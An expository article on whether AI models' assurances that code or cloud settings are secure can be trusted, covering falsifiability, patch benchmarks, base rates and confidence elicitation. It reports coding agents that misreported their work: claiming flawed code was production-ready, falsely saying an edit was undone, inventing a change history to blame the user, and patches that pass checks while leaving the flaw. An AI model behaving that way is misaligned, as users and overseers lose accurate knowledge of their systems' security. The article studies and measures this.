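# Verbal Assurances of Security from AI Models and Their Calibration

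## What a model claims when it says something is secure

An assurance is a statement by an AI model that something is secure, or that a named risk is gone. Large language models now write and review software, configure servers and manage cloud accounts, and they usually finish with a message telling the user how the work went. Many of these messages contain an assurance. A false assurance is one that is untrue or goes beyond the evidence the model had.

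One such case comes from the public bug tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a model that can run commands and edit files by itself). The agent presented code as production-ready, but the code contained 16 high-severity SQL injection flaws because it pasted outside input directly into database queries. An attacker can exploit such a flaw by typing database code into a field such as a search box, which the database then runs, potentially letting the attacker read or delete records. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) includes the case among 547 incidents with coding agents.

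The phrase "production-ready" implies that the queries are safe and that somebody checked them, without stating either. Readers have to work out what an assurance means before they can judge it.

### Four kinds of assurance

"This bucket is private" is an assurance about the state of a bucket, a container for files in a cloud storage service. It is true if only the people the owner means to admit can read those files. The bucket's access policy, permissions on single files, account-wide settings, or a forgotten sharing link can each let others in. A model that has read only the policy has checked only one of these. The assurance also holds only for a particular time, even if the model doesn't mention one, because a colleague can make the bucket public an hour later.

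"The vulnerability is fixed" is true only if the attack that used to work now fails, along with obvious variations on it. The fix must also be in the software that is running, which may not be the copy the model edited. Most users would also expect the program to still do its job, since deleting a login page would stop attacks on it but leave users unable to log in. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) likewise counts code as secure only if it passes every functional test and no exploit test succeeds against it.

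When a model says "I found no issues", it is literally reporting the result of its search, which gives little information about the software. The statement would be true even if the model had only glanced at one file out of four hundred. Users tend to hear "there are no issues", a claim about the software itself that requires much more evidence. Even as a report of a search, the statement is misleading unless the model examined the material that the user thinks it examined.

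A model that says "the key has been revoked" is reporting an action. The statement is true if the service that issued the key now refuses it. Removing the key from a configuration file or sending a revocation request that fails does not make it true. In another incident from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer told an agent to add new code and leave the existing code alone. The agent edited a configuration file anyway. It then said that it had undone the edit and that the version-control tool showed no changes, but the edit was still there.

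An action can also take place without the effect that its name implies. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of Markup, an image tool that Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018. Pictures cropped with Markup looked cropped, but in 2023 researchers found that the tool had only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left its data in the file. A credit card number cropped out of a photo could still be in the file. The statement "I have cropped out the card number" would have accurately described the command but falsely implied that the number was gone.

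A single message often combines claims about an action, a review and a state, as in "I removed the hard-coded password, checked the rest of the module and found nothing else, so the login is now secure." Good evidence that the model removed the password does not show that the login is secure.

### Why one exploit shows "insecure" and nothing comparable shows "secure"

One working attack is enough to show that a system is insecure, but calling it secure means claiming that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Herley (2016) worked out the consequences of this asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*.

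A break-in shows that a bank password is insecure, but nothing anyone could observe shows that a password is secure, because security includes future protection and a year without a break-in can be followed by a year with one. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, mentions having used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record does not show that the password is secure, nor does it refute someone who insists that it is insecure and just hasn't been attacked yet.

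Herley concludes that claims of the form "without X, you are not secure" are unfalsifiable, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title might suggest. Refuting such a claim would take a system that lacks X and is secure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. The claim that X is enough for security can be refuted by one successful attack. The same is true of a model's assurance that "your server is secure", although no observation can establish that the assurance was right. But nothing that happens afterwards can refute a model's warning that the server is insecure unless the user changes every key monthly. An evaluator who penalizes only refuted assurances will therefore favour models that warn about everything.

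*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) restates the asymmetry in mathematical logic. "This program is unsafe" means that there is an input on which the program produces a violation after some finite number of steps. Logicians call this a $\Sigma_1$ statement. If it is true, a single example proves it, and anyone can rerun the example. "This program is safe" means that for every input, no violation occurs after any number of steps. This is a $\Pi_1$ statement, and no finite list of passed tests establishes it. Only a proof does, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general method can certify every safe program.

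Kang and Kim also ask whether a clever AI could get around this. Suppose a model proposes attacks, a checker runs each one, and the search stops after a fixed number of attempts. Any exploit this system reports is real, but they prove that it will wrongly report no exploit for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model's proposals are. A better model finds more of the exploits within the limit, but a report of none still doesn't guarantee that the program is safe. The same applies to any model that has searched for a while and says it found no issues.

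The theorem's "infinitely many" refers to all possible programs, however, and gives no error rate for the ones people write. The theorem also does not rule out a proof that one particular program is safe. If someone knows a limit on how far the search has to go, an exhaustive search up to that limit that finds nothing proves that the program is safe.

### Claims that someone can test

Herley's own paper offers a partial solution. If the defender writes down definite goals, for instance that a password must survive a given number of guesses, people can observe whether a password meets them. Meeting the goals does not guarantee a secure outcome, since an attacker may do something they did not cover, such as looking over the user's shoulder. Herley also allows that a claim that some measure improves security becomes falsifiable once its author states definite conditions under which the measure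 should make a visible difference. A condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because one can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough.

Böhme develops this into something like a reply, though it directly addresses a later argument by Herley and the security researcher Van Oorschot that nobody can rigorously prove a real-world system invulnerable to all attacks. Böhme agrees, but points out that a proof of security guarantees only that certain properties hold within a model of the system if certain assumptions are met. When an attack succeeds anyway, it shows which property was missing or which assumption was wrong, and the next version of the claim can account for it.

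One example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers verified its 8,700 lines of code with 200,000 lines of proof, including a proof that information does not leak in violation of a stated policy. Four years after that proof, the Spectre attack broke the confidentiality it was supposed to guarantee. Spectre recovers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to do its work. Anyone who had read the proof as "seL4 keeps secrets" was wrong, because confidentiality also requires that running time does not depend on the secret. Herley and Böhme agree that nobody can certify a real system as secure without qualification, and that is enough for judging a model's statement. They disagree mostly about how much comfort to take from a claim that improves each time it fails.

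Other work on the foundations of security and testing supports the same advice. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) describes every security claim as relative to a given system and attacker model, and adds that all such claims have a limited lifetime. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) works out which requirements black-box tests can refute or verify. It treats a test as an attempt to refute the hypothesis that a system meets a requirement, so a test needs a stated requirement.

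A useful assurance therefore states its object, the property it claims, the attacker it has in mind, the version it applies to and the evidence behind it. Take "the code is secure and production-ready". With invented details, a scoped version might run:

> "In the orders service at commit 4f2a, a customer with an ordinary login cannot inject SQL through the search and checkout pages. I read all 14 queries behind those pages, and each passes user input to the database separately from the command. I also sent 200 standard injection strings to each page, and none changed a query. I did not look at the admin pages."

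| Part of the claim | In the example | What another person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The search and checkout pages | Whether those pages use any query beyond the 14 |
| Property | User input cannot become part of a database command | Whether some input does change a query |
| Attacker | A customer with an ordinary login | Whether an attack works from such an account |
| Version | Commit 4f2a, one saved state of the code | Whether the live site runs that commit |
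| Evidence | 14 queries read, 200 strings sent to each page | Whether the session log contains those reads and requests |

The scoped claim still covers every possible input, so the 200 strings do not establish it. Most of the support for it comes from how the queries are built. If user input never enters the text of a command, it doesn't matter which input the attacker picks. That amounts to a short proof, and like the proof for seL4, it rests on an assumption, in this case that the database library keeps user input separate from the command text.

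A scoped claim doesn't fully answer the user, who wanted to know whether to launch the site and has learned only about two pages. An attacker could still target the admin pages. But the user can now see that those pages were not examined, which "production-ready" concealed. Swierzy and Pohl (2025) remark in *Make Security Scientific Again*, a set of seminar slides, that vague formulations "are rarely wrong but do not provide much value".

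### Degrees of certainty

A model's output can also include verbalized confidence, which is a stated degree of certainty, either as a number ("I am 80% confident that this patch closes the hole") or in words such as "almost certainly".

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. Suppose a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of 100 days. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 of them and overconfident if it rains on only 50. Calibration only shows up over many statements, so a single dry day shows very little about the forecaster, and a single assurance of security can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated.

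A useful confidence score needs discrimination, the ability to rank true claims above false ones, as well as calibration. In a town where it rains on 80% of days, a forecaster who says "80%" every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Siddiq and colleagues describe the same problem in security. They had models write 20 programs for each task, tested them all, and used the share that passed as one of several confidence scores for each program. If 12 passed, every program scores 60%, which is perfectly calibrated for the task but doesn't distinguish the 12 that passed from the 8 that failed. A score can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. A model that gives 99% to every secure program and 95% to every insecure one ranks them perfectly, but a user who accepts anything above 90% will install all the insecure ones.

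A percentage also has to refer to a defined outcome. In Siddiq and colleagues' study, "80% secure" can be right or wrong because they defined "secure" in advance to mean that the functional tests pass and the exploit tests fail. The number is the chance of that result and doesn't cover attacks that the tests leave out.

Instead of giving a number, a model may hedge, limiting the certainty or scope of a claim while still making it. "The patch appears to stop the injection, though I could not run it against the live database" is an informative hedge because it tells the user what to check next. "No system is ever completely secure" is uninformative because it applies equally to every system. A model may go further and abstain, declining to give a verdict or handing the question to someone else. For a model that has only seen the source code, the best answer available may well be an abstention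 such as "I can't tell from the source code whether this bucket is public; look at the account settings."

### Mistakes, unsupported claims and lies

An assurance of security can be mistaken, unsupported, or a lie. A model might rerun an attack against its own patch, see the attack fail, and report the hole as closed, when a firewall on the test machine had blocked the attempt. That assurance is mistaken because the model had evidence, but its evidence was misleading. If a model reports that the attack now fails without having run it, the assurance is unsupported, even if the patch works. An assurance is a lie only if the speaker believes it is untrue and intends the listener to accept it.

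An unsupported claim and a lie can look identical from the outside. Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" when a model claims to have done or investigated something but there is no evidence that it did, and "fabrication" when there is also forged evidence, such as a fake terminal log. They say explicitly that they are describing patterns in the output and make no claim about the model's intent. In one of their incidents, an agent broke a program, invented a history of code changes to explain the crash, and later wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." There is no particular reason to think this apparent confession is more reliable about the agent's motives than the invented history was about the code.

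Most measurements don't need to establish whether a model intended to deceive. An evaluator can check whether an assurance was true by comparing it with the system, and whether it was supported by comparing it with the record of what the model read and ran. Siddiq and colleagues ask whether models "know" that their code is insecure, but they mean only that stated confidence agrees with test results. Intent matters for predicting how a model will behave when nobody is checking. A model that misreads firewalls will presumably misread them at about the same rate when unchecked, whereas a model that lies might be accurate only while it is being inspected.

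## Deciding whether a security claim was true

An oracle is a procedure for deciding whether a claim was true by examining the system itself, not the record of what the model did. For a security claim, it might be a scan that takes seconds, an attack on the system, or a day-long code review by an expert. Oracles that take less effort miss more false assurances, so any figure for how often a model is right about security depends partly on which oracle was used.

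### Scanners, tests and a single exploit

A static scanner checks code or configuration files against a list of rules without running them. Checkov, a scanner for cloud configurations, has rules that a storage bucket must have a public access block and that servers must use only encrypted disks. A clean result means only that the scanner found no violations of its rules. It may have no rule for a flaw specific to one company's program, such as a page that shows one customer's invoices to another. A configuration scanner also doesn't check the live account, where the settings may differ from those in the file.

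Building the program and running its functional tests shows that a change hasn't broken what the tests cover. Developers mostly write these tests with ordinary users in mind, so passing them is weak evidence about attackers. The tests can catch a patch that removes a vulnerability by removing the feature that contains it, but only if they exercise that feature. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes patching agents that deleted a function or made it return early, and their patches passed validation on projects with few tests. These agents were also the fastest. A system that accepted the first patch to pass would have accepted mostly bad ones, so Kim and colleagues gave priority to the agents that more often produced correct patches. They call a patch "plausible" if it compiles, stops the known attack and passes the tests, and point out that such a patch can still leave the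 defect in place.

A proof-of-concept exploit is an input or program that shows someone can trigger a vulnerability. Running it again after a repair tests the vulnerability directly. If the exploit still works, the assurance was false. If it fails, that shows only that this one attack no longer works, and a patch can block one attack without repairing much.

An example comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*. It concerns a 2022 vulnerability in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. mruby first compiles a program into simple instructions and then runs them on a virtual machine. When a function call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler passes each one separately. With 15 or more, it has to pack them into a single array. In plain words, the faulty code worked like this:

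```
1  Compiler:  packing should start at 13 positional arguments
              if there is a keyword argument, otherwise at 14
2  Compiler:  pack the arguments if there are 14 positional arguments
3  Machine:   if the call has 15 arguments or more, expect a packed array
4  Machine:   read the arguments out of that array
```

Line 1 is right, because 13 positional arguments, the keyword argument and the value being assigned make 15. Line 2 doesn't use that total and always checks for 14, so the compiler passes the 15 arguments without packing them into an array. At line 3, the machine counts 15 and proceeds as if they were in an array. At line 4, it uses an ordinary value as the array's address, reads memory outside the permitted area and crashes.

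The developers corrected line 2. The agent instead added a check just before line 4 that the first argument is an array. The exploit no longer crashed the program, so the patch passed. But the compiler still sends the arguments unpacked, and other routines in the machine read them without the new check. A similar assignment to part of an array still causes the illegal read. If the first argument is an array, the new check passes, and the machine unpacks it as if it were the whole list of arguments. The program then gives a wrong answer without crashing.

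This repair stopped the supplied input from crashing mruby, and a claim limited to that would have been true. The vulnerability remained, so an evaluator who only reran the exploit would have wrongly scored "The vulnerability is fixed" as true.

The agent had patched the place where the program crashed. A crash report lists the crash stack, which is the chain of function calls in progress when the program failed, but the original mistake may be elsewhere. Shen and colleagues studied this problem on SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 C and C++ repair tasks. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the supplied exploit in 97.3% of the tasks, and 81% of its patches edited a function on the crash stack. That is often the right place, since the developers' own fix was there in most of the tasks. In 92 tasks, however, the developers' fix was elsewhere, and 64% of the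 agent's patches for these still edited a function on the stack while stopping the exploit. These patches are suspect, but 64% is not a failure rate, because some of them may be good repairs in an unusual place.

### Exploit variants and ordinary behaviour

To measure a failure rate, Shen and colleagues built 213 new tasks from old vulnerabilities in 32 projects. They chose only vulnerabilities whose proper fix lies outside the crash stack, which makes the tasks harder than a typical mix. They also moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, because the models might have memorized published fixes. On SEC-bench, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely matched the developers' published fix.

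They then tested every patch against variants of the original exploit. They generated these by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. A fuzzer that started along the path of the original exploit produced a median of 33 new variants per vulnerability, and one that searched more widely produced a median of 4. The patched program had to block every variant, pass the project's own tests, and give the same output on harmless inputs as a copy with a hand-checked repair.

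| Agent and model | Stops the original exploit | Stops the variants too | Also preserves behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |

Shen and colleagues scored patches, not the messages that came with them. But if Codex had ended every task with "the vulnerability is fixed", an evaluator who tested only the original exploit would have counted 97% of those assurances as true, while one who ran the full set of checks would have counted 59%. Testing only the original exploit also produces the wrong ranking. On that test, OpenHands, an open-source agent, does much better with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but on the full set it does slightly worse.

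The last column, which compares outputs, also caught security failures, although a program that prints the wrong thing isn't necessarily open to attack. Eighteen Codex patches failed only this comparison, and when Shen and colleagues read them, they found that none had fixed the vulnerability. Wrong output was often a sign that the agent had left the original mistake in place and worked around it later in the program. Other patches did damage by removing too much code. One agent stopped an overflow in nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block that extracted details of encrypted connections.

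Shen and colleagues found by manual inspection that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed all these checks still left part of the original cause in place, because none of the generated inputs reached it. Comparing outputs also requires a correctly repaired copy of the program, which nobody has when a model is fixing a new vulnerability. The user can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one instead, but their outputs may differ even when the patch is correct, because a fix sometimes has to change the old behaviour.

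### Comparing infrastructure plans

Many assurances concern cloud configurations, which usually have no crash to reproduce. Terraform, a tool that creates servers, storage and access rules from text files, can produce a plan that lists the changes it would make before it makes them. A reviewer can compare the plans from before and after a repair.

In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) used such a comparison as the last of five layers of checking. They used 68 real configurations from public code repositories and 28 with a single planted defect. Each model received the file and the text of one scanner finding, was told to make the smallest patch that addressed the finding, and had one attempt. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all far behind current models. The counts below are for Gemini.

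| Layer | What a pass means | Repairs that pass, of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Targeted rescan | The original finding is gone | 80 |
| 2. Full scan | The scanner has no findings at all | 10 |
| 3. Validation | The file is well formed | 87 |
| 4. Plan | Terraform can work out the changes | 38 |
| 5. Plan comparison | The plans from before and after can be compared | 37 |

One repair was to a policy that allowed every storage action on every resource. The model split the policy into two statements, one that named a specific resource and one that kept the wildcard, the asterisk that stands for "everything". A rescan no longer reported the finding. The new file was well formed, and Terraform produced a plan from it. The comparison showed that the text of the policy had changed, but it took someone who understood access policies to see that the second statement still gave unrestricted access to storage.

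Alsaid and colleagues call this a deceptive fix, meaning that the original finding has disappeared, the file is valid and Terraform can plan it, but the danger the scanner's rule was meant to prevent remains. "Deceptive" describes the result, not a motive. The prompt gave the models the finding without explaining its purpose, and Alsaid and colleagues say they could not tell from the repairs whether any model had deliberately evaded a rule.

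The five layers test different things, which is why more repairs pass the third than the second. A lower count at a later layer therefore does not necessarily mean that fewer repairs were good. A file that already had other problems fails the full scan even after a perfect repair, and the models were instructed to leave those problems alone. Many of the real configurations could not produce a plan even before the repair, because the test environment lacked components they needed. The final count of 37 is the number of repairs that human reviewers could compare.

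The reviewers judged all 23 planted-defect repairs in this group to be genuine. Of Gemini's 14 repairs to real configurations, they judged 10 deceptive and 3 genuine, and 1 had left the finding in place. The other two models had 9 and 8 deceptive repairs out of 14. When Alsaid and colleagues added supporting files so that more configurations could produce a plan, another 31 of Gemini's real-world repairs became comparable, and none was deceptive. Pooling the two sets of real-world repairs lowers Gemini's share of deceptive repairs from 71% (10 of 14) to 22% (10 of 45).

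The 71% has a more serious problem. Nine of the ten deceptive fixes involve a single scanner rule, CKV2_AWS_11, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a ban on wildcards in access policies. In Checkov's own list, that identifier belongs to a rule requiring every virtual private cloud to keep a log of its network traffic. They may only have written down the wrong identifier, but if the models were responding to a finding about logging, a surviving wildcard doesn't show that they evaded it. They also report that the deceptive fixes passed all five layers, but nine of the ten introduced new scanner findings, which would fail the second layer. The storage policy illustrates well how a repair can satisfy a rule and defeat its purpose, but the 71% is not a usable estimate of how often that happens.

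A Terraform plan also doesn't establish what is true in the cloud account. Alsaid and colleagues used made-up login details and never applied any of the changes. They suggest adding a policy simulator, which works out what each user could do under the old and new rules. Somebody could go further and test the claim "this bucket is private" by trying to open a file in the live bucket from an account with no right to it. A successful read would refute the claim, and a refusal would at least reflect settings outside the Terraform file.

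### Expert review

An expert can examine what caused a vulnerability and whether the patch removes that cause. The best data on what expert review adds come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Its 2025 final used 63 vulnerabilities, most of them written for the competition and inserted into real open-source software.

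After the competition, *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and a much simpler agent, which searches the code and writes a patch, on the same vulnerabilities. Both agents used models from 2025 and started with a working exploit and the crash report. Automatic validation built the program, reran the exploit and ran the functional tests. Two experts then read the patches that had passed and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from the simpler agent (46%).

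Some of the rejected patches treated a symptom without fixing its cause. For instance, an agent would limit the number of iterations of an endless loop without fixing what made it endless. In the web server library mongoose, agents patched the source files listed in the crash report but missed a merged copy of the same code. Other patches stopped the attack but broke something else, such as a repair to an image library that gave pixels along the edges the wrong colour. Because the experts counted both kinds as wrong, the 38% and 46% are higher than the share of patches that left a hole open.

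Stronger automatic checks seem to help. Before submitting a patch, the more accurate systems in the competition tested it against several exploits, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review the patch. Two of these systems had 16% and 21% of their patches rejected. One team had no rejections, but it filtered its patches so strictly that it may have submitted mainly the easy ones. Because the teams differed in many other ways, Zhang and colleagues could not say how much any one check contributed.

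Experts can also find differences between tools that automatic checks miss. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex with the patching agent Kumushi on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++. Rerunning the exploit, running the tests and trying fuzzed variants showed no statistically significant difference between the two. Human experts then compared the patches for the 144 vulnerabilities that both tools had plausibly patched, without knowing which tool had written which. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and called 37 a tie. If the tools were equally good, a split at least that uneven among the 107 clear preferences would occur less than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues built Kumushi, so it matters that the experts judged blind.

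Expert review takes time. Zhang and colleagues spent a person-week reviewing the Claude Code patches, which cost about $120 in model usage to produce. Experts also disagree. When three reviewers sorted 30 Terraform repairs for Alsaid and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed about 87% of the time on average. Treating the developers' own patch as the correct answer is no safer, because developers also sometimes fix symptoms instead of causes. Shen and colleagues discarded tasks whose official fix turned out not to address the cause.

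### What a clean report is worth

All of these checks start from a known vulnerability. "I found no issues" doesn't identify one, so there is no exploit to rerun, and the reader has to judge the claim by how often the reviewer misses vulnerabilities.

Suppose a model reviews 100 configurations, of which 40 are flawed. It catches 70% of the flawed ones and never raises a false alarm. It therefore flags 28 configurations and gives a clean report on the other 72, which are the 60 secure ones and the 12 flawed ones it missed. A clean report raises the chance that a configuration is secure from 60% to 60/72, or 83%. The report is evidence of security, but about one clean report in six is wrong.

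In general, if a share $p$ of configurations is flawed and the reviewer catches a share $d$ of those, with no false alarms, then

$$P(\text{secure} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{1-p}{(1-p) + p(1-d)}$$

Zhang and colleagues' results on 63 vulnerabilities give some idea of realistic values of $d$. They ran ordinary fuzzing on the vulnerable parts of each program, three times, for up to six hours on 16 processor cores, and found 34 of the 63. The competing systems, most of which added language models to fuzzing, found 22 of the other 29. The table applies the formula using each of these rates as the chance of catching a flawed configuration, still assuming that 40% are flawed.

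| Search | Share of flaws found | Chance that a clean report is right |
|---|---|---|
| No search at all | 0% | 60% |
| Fuzzing, Java programs | 4 of 23 (17%) | 64% |
| Fuzzing, all programs | 34 of 63 (54%) | 77% |
| The reviewer in the example | 70% | 83% |
| Fuzzing, C programs | 30 of 40 (75%) | 86% |
| Fuzzing and the competing systems together | 56 of 63 (89%) | 93% |

With the same fuzzing method, a clean report is strong evidence that a C program is secure but almost no evidence that a Java program is, raising the chance from 60% to only 64%. A detection rate measured on one kind of system may not hold for another. For a clean report to be right 99% of the time, the reviewer would have to catch 98.5% of flawed configurations.

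The share of configurations that are flawed to begin with matters just as much. With the 70% reviewer, a clean report is right 97% of the time if only 10% of configurations are flawed, and 45% of the time if 80% are. A clean report from the same model can therefore deserve much less trust for a hurried prototype than for a carefully maintained system. False alarms make less difference. If the reviewer in the example also flagged a tenth of the secure configurations, the 83% would fall only to 82%, though users would waste time on the alarms.

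Measuring $d$ is difficult for penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with the owner's permission to look for weaknesses. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody usually knows every vulnerability in a realistic target. An evaluator can only count how many of the known ones an agent found. The vulnerabilities that everyone has overlooked are presumably the hardest to find, and they don't count as misses, so the measured detection rate is probably too high. Conde and colleagues recommend having experts review any finding that isn't on the list of known vulnerabilities and adding it if it proves real.

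They also warn that one run of an agent is rarely representative, because small differences early on can send it down a different path, so they advise repeating the run and pooling the findings. If two runs each caught 70% of flawed configurations independently, both would miss only 9%, and a second clean report would raise the chance that the configuration is secure from 83% to 94%. If the second run missed exactly the same flaws as the first, the chance would stay at 83%. Two runs of the same model will probably fall in between, so an evaluator should measure how much their findings overlap before treating a second clean report as independent confirmation.

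### A hundred failed attacks

A model may also support an assurance with a count, as in "I tried 100 attacks and none succeeded." If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 100 attempts, the limit is about 3%.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, all 100 fail with probability $(1-r)^{100}$. At $r = 0.03$ this is $0.97^{100}$, or just under 5%. A success rate above 3% would therefore have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

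The rule assumes that past and future attempts are drawn at random from the same pool. That can be reasonable for accidents, such as ordinary users typing odd characters into a form, but attackers choose their attempts. If a login page lets in anyone who types one particular string out of a billion, 100 random strings will almost certainly fail. The success rate for random strings is indeed far below 3%, but an attacker who finds the string in the source code gets in on the first try.

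Some vulnerabilities in the AI Cyber Challenge lay behind a condition that random changes to an input almost never meet, such as a mathematical test or a requirement that the data be correctly compressed. Fuzzers could try inputs for hours without reaching them. Several competing systems reached them by having a language model read the code, work out the condition and write an input that met it. Applying the rule of three to the fuzzers' failed attempts would have given a tiny upper limit on the success rate, even though someone could exploit the vulnerabilities deliberately.

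The 100 attempts may not be independent. If a model sends 100 standard injection strings and a filter blocks all of them for containing the same character, the result is closer to one failed attack than to 100. The user would learn more from a list of the different kinds of attack, with the reason each one failed, than from the total.

The rule works better on the assurances themselves, because an evaluator can sample them at random without an attacker influencing the selection. If experts check every repair in a random sample of 100 "fixed" reports from a model's ordinary work and find that all 100 reports were true, the rate of false assurances is probably below 3% for similar work by the same model. That limit no longer holds if the model changes, the work becomes harder, or someone starts writing code specifically to fool the model.

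## Getting a stated confidence from the model

An oracle shows whether an assurance was true. To tell whether the model was overconfident, an evaluator also needs a confidence level to compare with that result, and most assurances don't include one. The several ways to get one can produce very different numbers for the same claim.

As an invented example, suppose a company's web servers use the addresses 10.0.4.0 to 10.0.4.255 and its office Wi-Fi uses 10.0.5.0 to 10.0.5.255. The company's firewall blocks every connection that no rule allows. A model has written this rule for the database:

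```
allow tcp from 10.0.4.0/23 to database port 5432
```

The model then generates a false assurance that only the web servers can reach the database. A /24 address range would have covered the 256 web server addresses, but the /23 range covers 512, so anyone on the office Wi-Fi can connect too.

### Five ways to ask

The simplest method is to request a number after the model has answered. The evaluator sends the rule, the list of addresses and this question:

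> "How likely is it that only the web servers can reach the database under this rule? Reply with a probability from 0 to 100 and nothing else."

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes one short call and works with any model that produces text. Siddiq and colleagues asked in a separate call after the model had written its code. They asked about security and function separately, and for the security question they told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, so that the two estimates would influence each other less. The typical failure is that nearly all the numbers are high, so a model that has misread the /23 might still reply "95".

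The evaluator can ask for confidence words instead:

> "How likely is it that the claim is true? Choose one: almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely, almost no chance."

The model might express its confidence with a phrase such as "almost certain". This takes about the same compute as giving a number, and users may find it easier to read, but somebody has to decide what number each phrase stands for.

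Token probabilities come from a step before the text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The evaluator offers two labelled answers and looks at the probabilities of the labels:

> "Claim: under this rule, only the web servers can reach the database. Is the claim (A) true or (B) false? The claim is"

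If A gets a probability of 0.72 and B gets 0.18, with the rest going to other tokens, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 80%. This also takes one call, but only some providers reveal these probabilities. Siddiq and colleagues could get them for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but not from the service that ran Qwen3-Coder-Next.

A cruder version combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the model's answer, but this mostly measures how predictable the wording is. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which each word follows naturally from the last. The wording of "The database is now secure" is just as predictable, whether or not the database is secure.

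Another method is to ask the same question several times in separate sessions and measure the agreement across samples:

> "Under this rule, can any computer other than the web servers reach the database? Answer yes or no."

If seven of ten runs answer "no", the confidence in the assurance is 70%. In general, if the original answer is $Y$ and $M$ further runs give the answers $Y_1, \dots, Y_M$, the confidence is the share of runs that match:

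$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[Y_i = Y]$$

Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one, but they need no special access. The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten runs misread the /23, agreement is still 100%. The pass rate that Siddiq and colleagues used as a confidence score looks similar, but it is calculated from the oracle's results, so it can't predict them.

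Finally, the evaluator can have the model list possible flaws before it gives a number:

> "List every way a computer other than the web servers could reach the database under this rule. Check each one against the list of addresses. Then give the probability, from 0 to 100, that only the web servers can reach it."

A good response would show that the range runs to 10.0.5.255 and includes the office Wi-Fi, and would end with a number such as "2". A poor one would mention stolen passwords and undiscovered firewall bugs but not the Wi-Fi, and would lower the number to 75.

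| Method | Cost | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number after the answer | One short call | Text only | Nearly every number is high |
| Confidence words | One short call | Text only | The words have no fixed values |
| Token probabilities | One short call | Probabilities from the provider | They may reflect the wording more than the claim |
| Agreement across samples | One call per sample | Text only | Repeated mistakes look like certainty |
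| Flaws first, then a number | One longer call | Text only | The number falls whether or not the model finds the flaw |

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several such signals predicted which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could solve. The results therefore concern correctness in general, not security. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to solvable and unsolvable problems, agreement among five answers reached 0.78. This was hardly better than the 0.76 for token probabilities, which need only one answer and so a fifth of the computation. Without extra training, no method that judged the problem before the model had attempted it scored above 0.57.

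### From 2022 to 2026

Early work on whether models can report their own uncertainty also concerned general knowledge and reasoning. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the true-or-false question above. The researchers had models at Anthropic answer questions and then judge their own answers. The largest model's probabilities were reasonably calibrated when the prompt included 20 worked examples, but without examples they were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. The models were also worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people.

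Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, as a number or a word, after answering each arithmetic problem. When they tested it on unfamiliar kinds of problem, the numerical confidences were more accurate than token probabilities on problems with several correct answers, but less accurate on multiplication and division.

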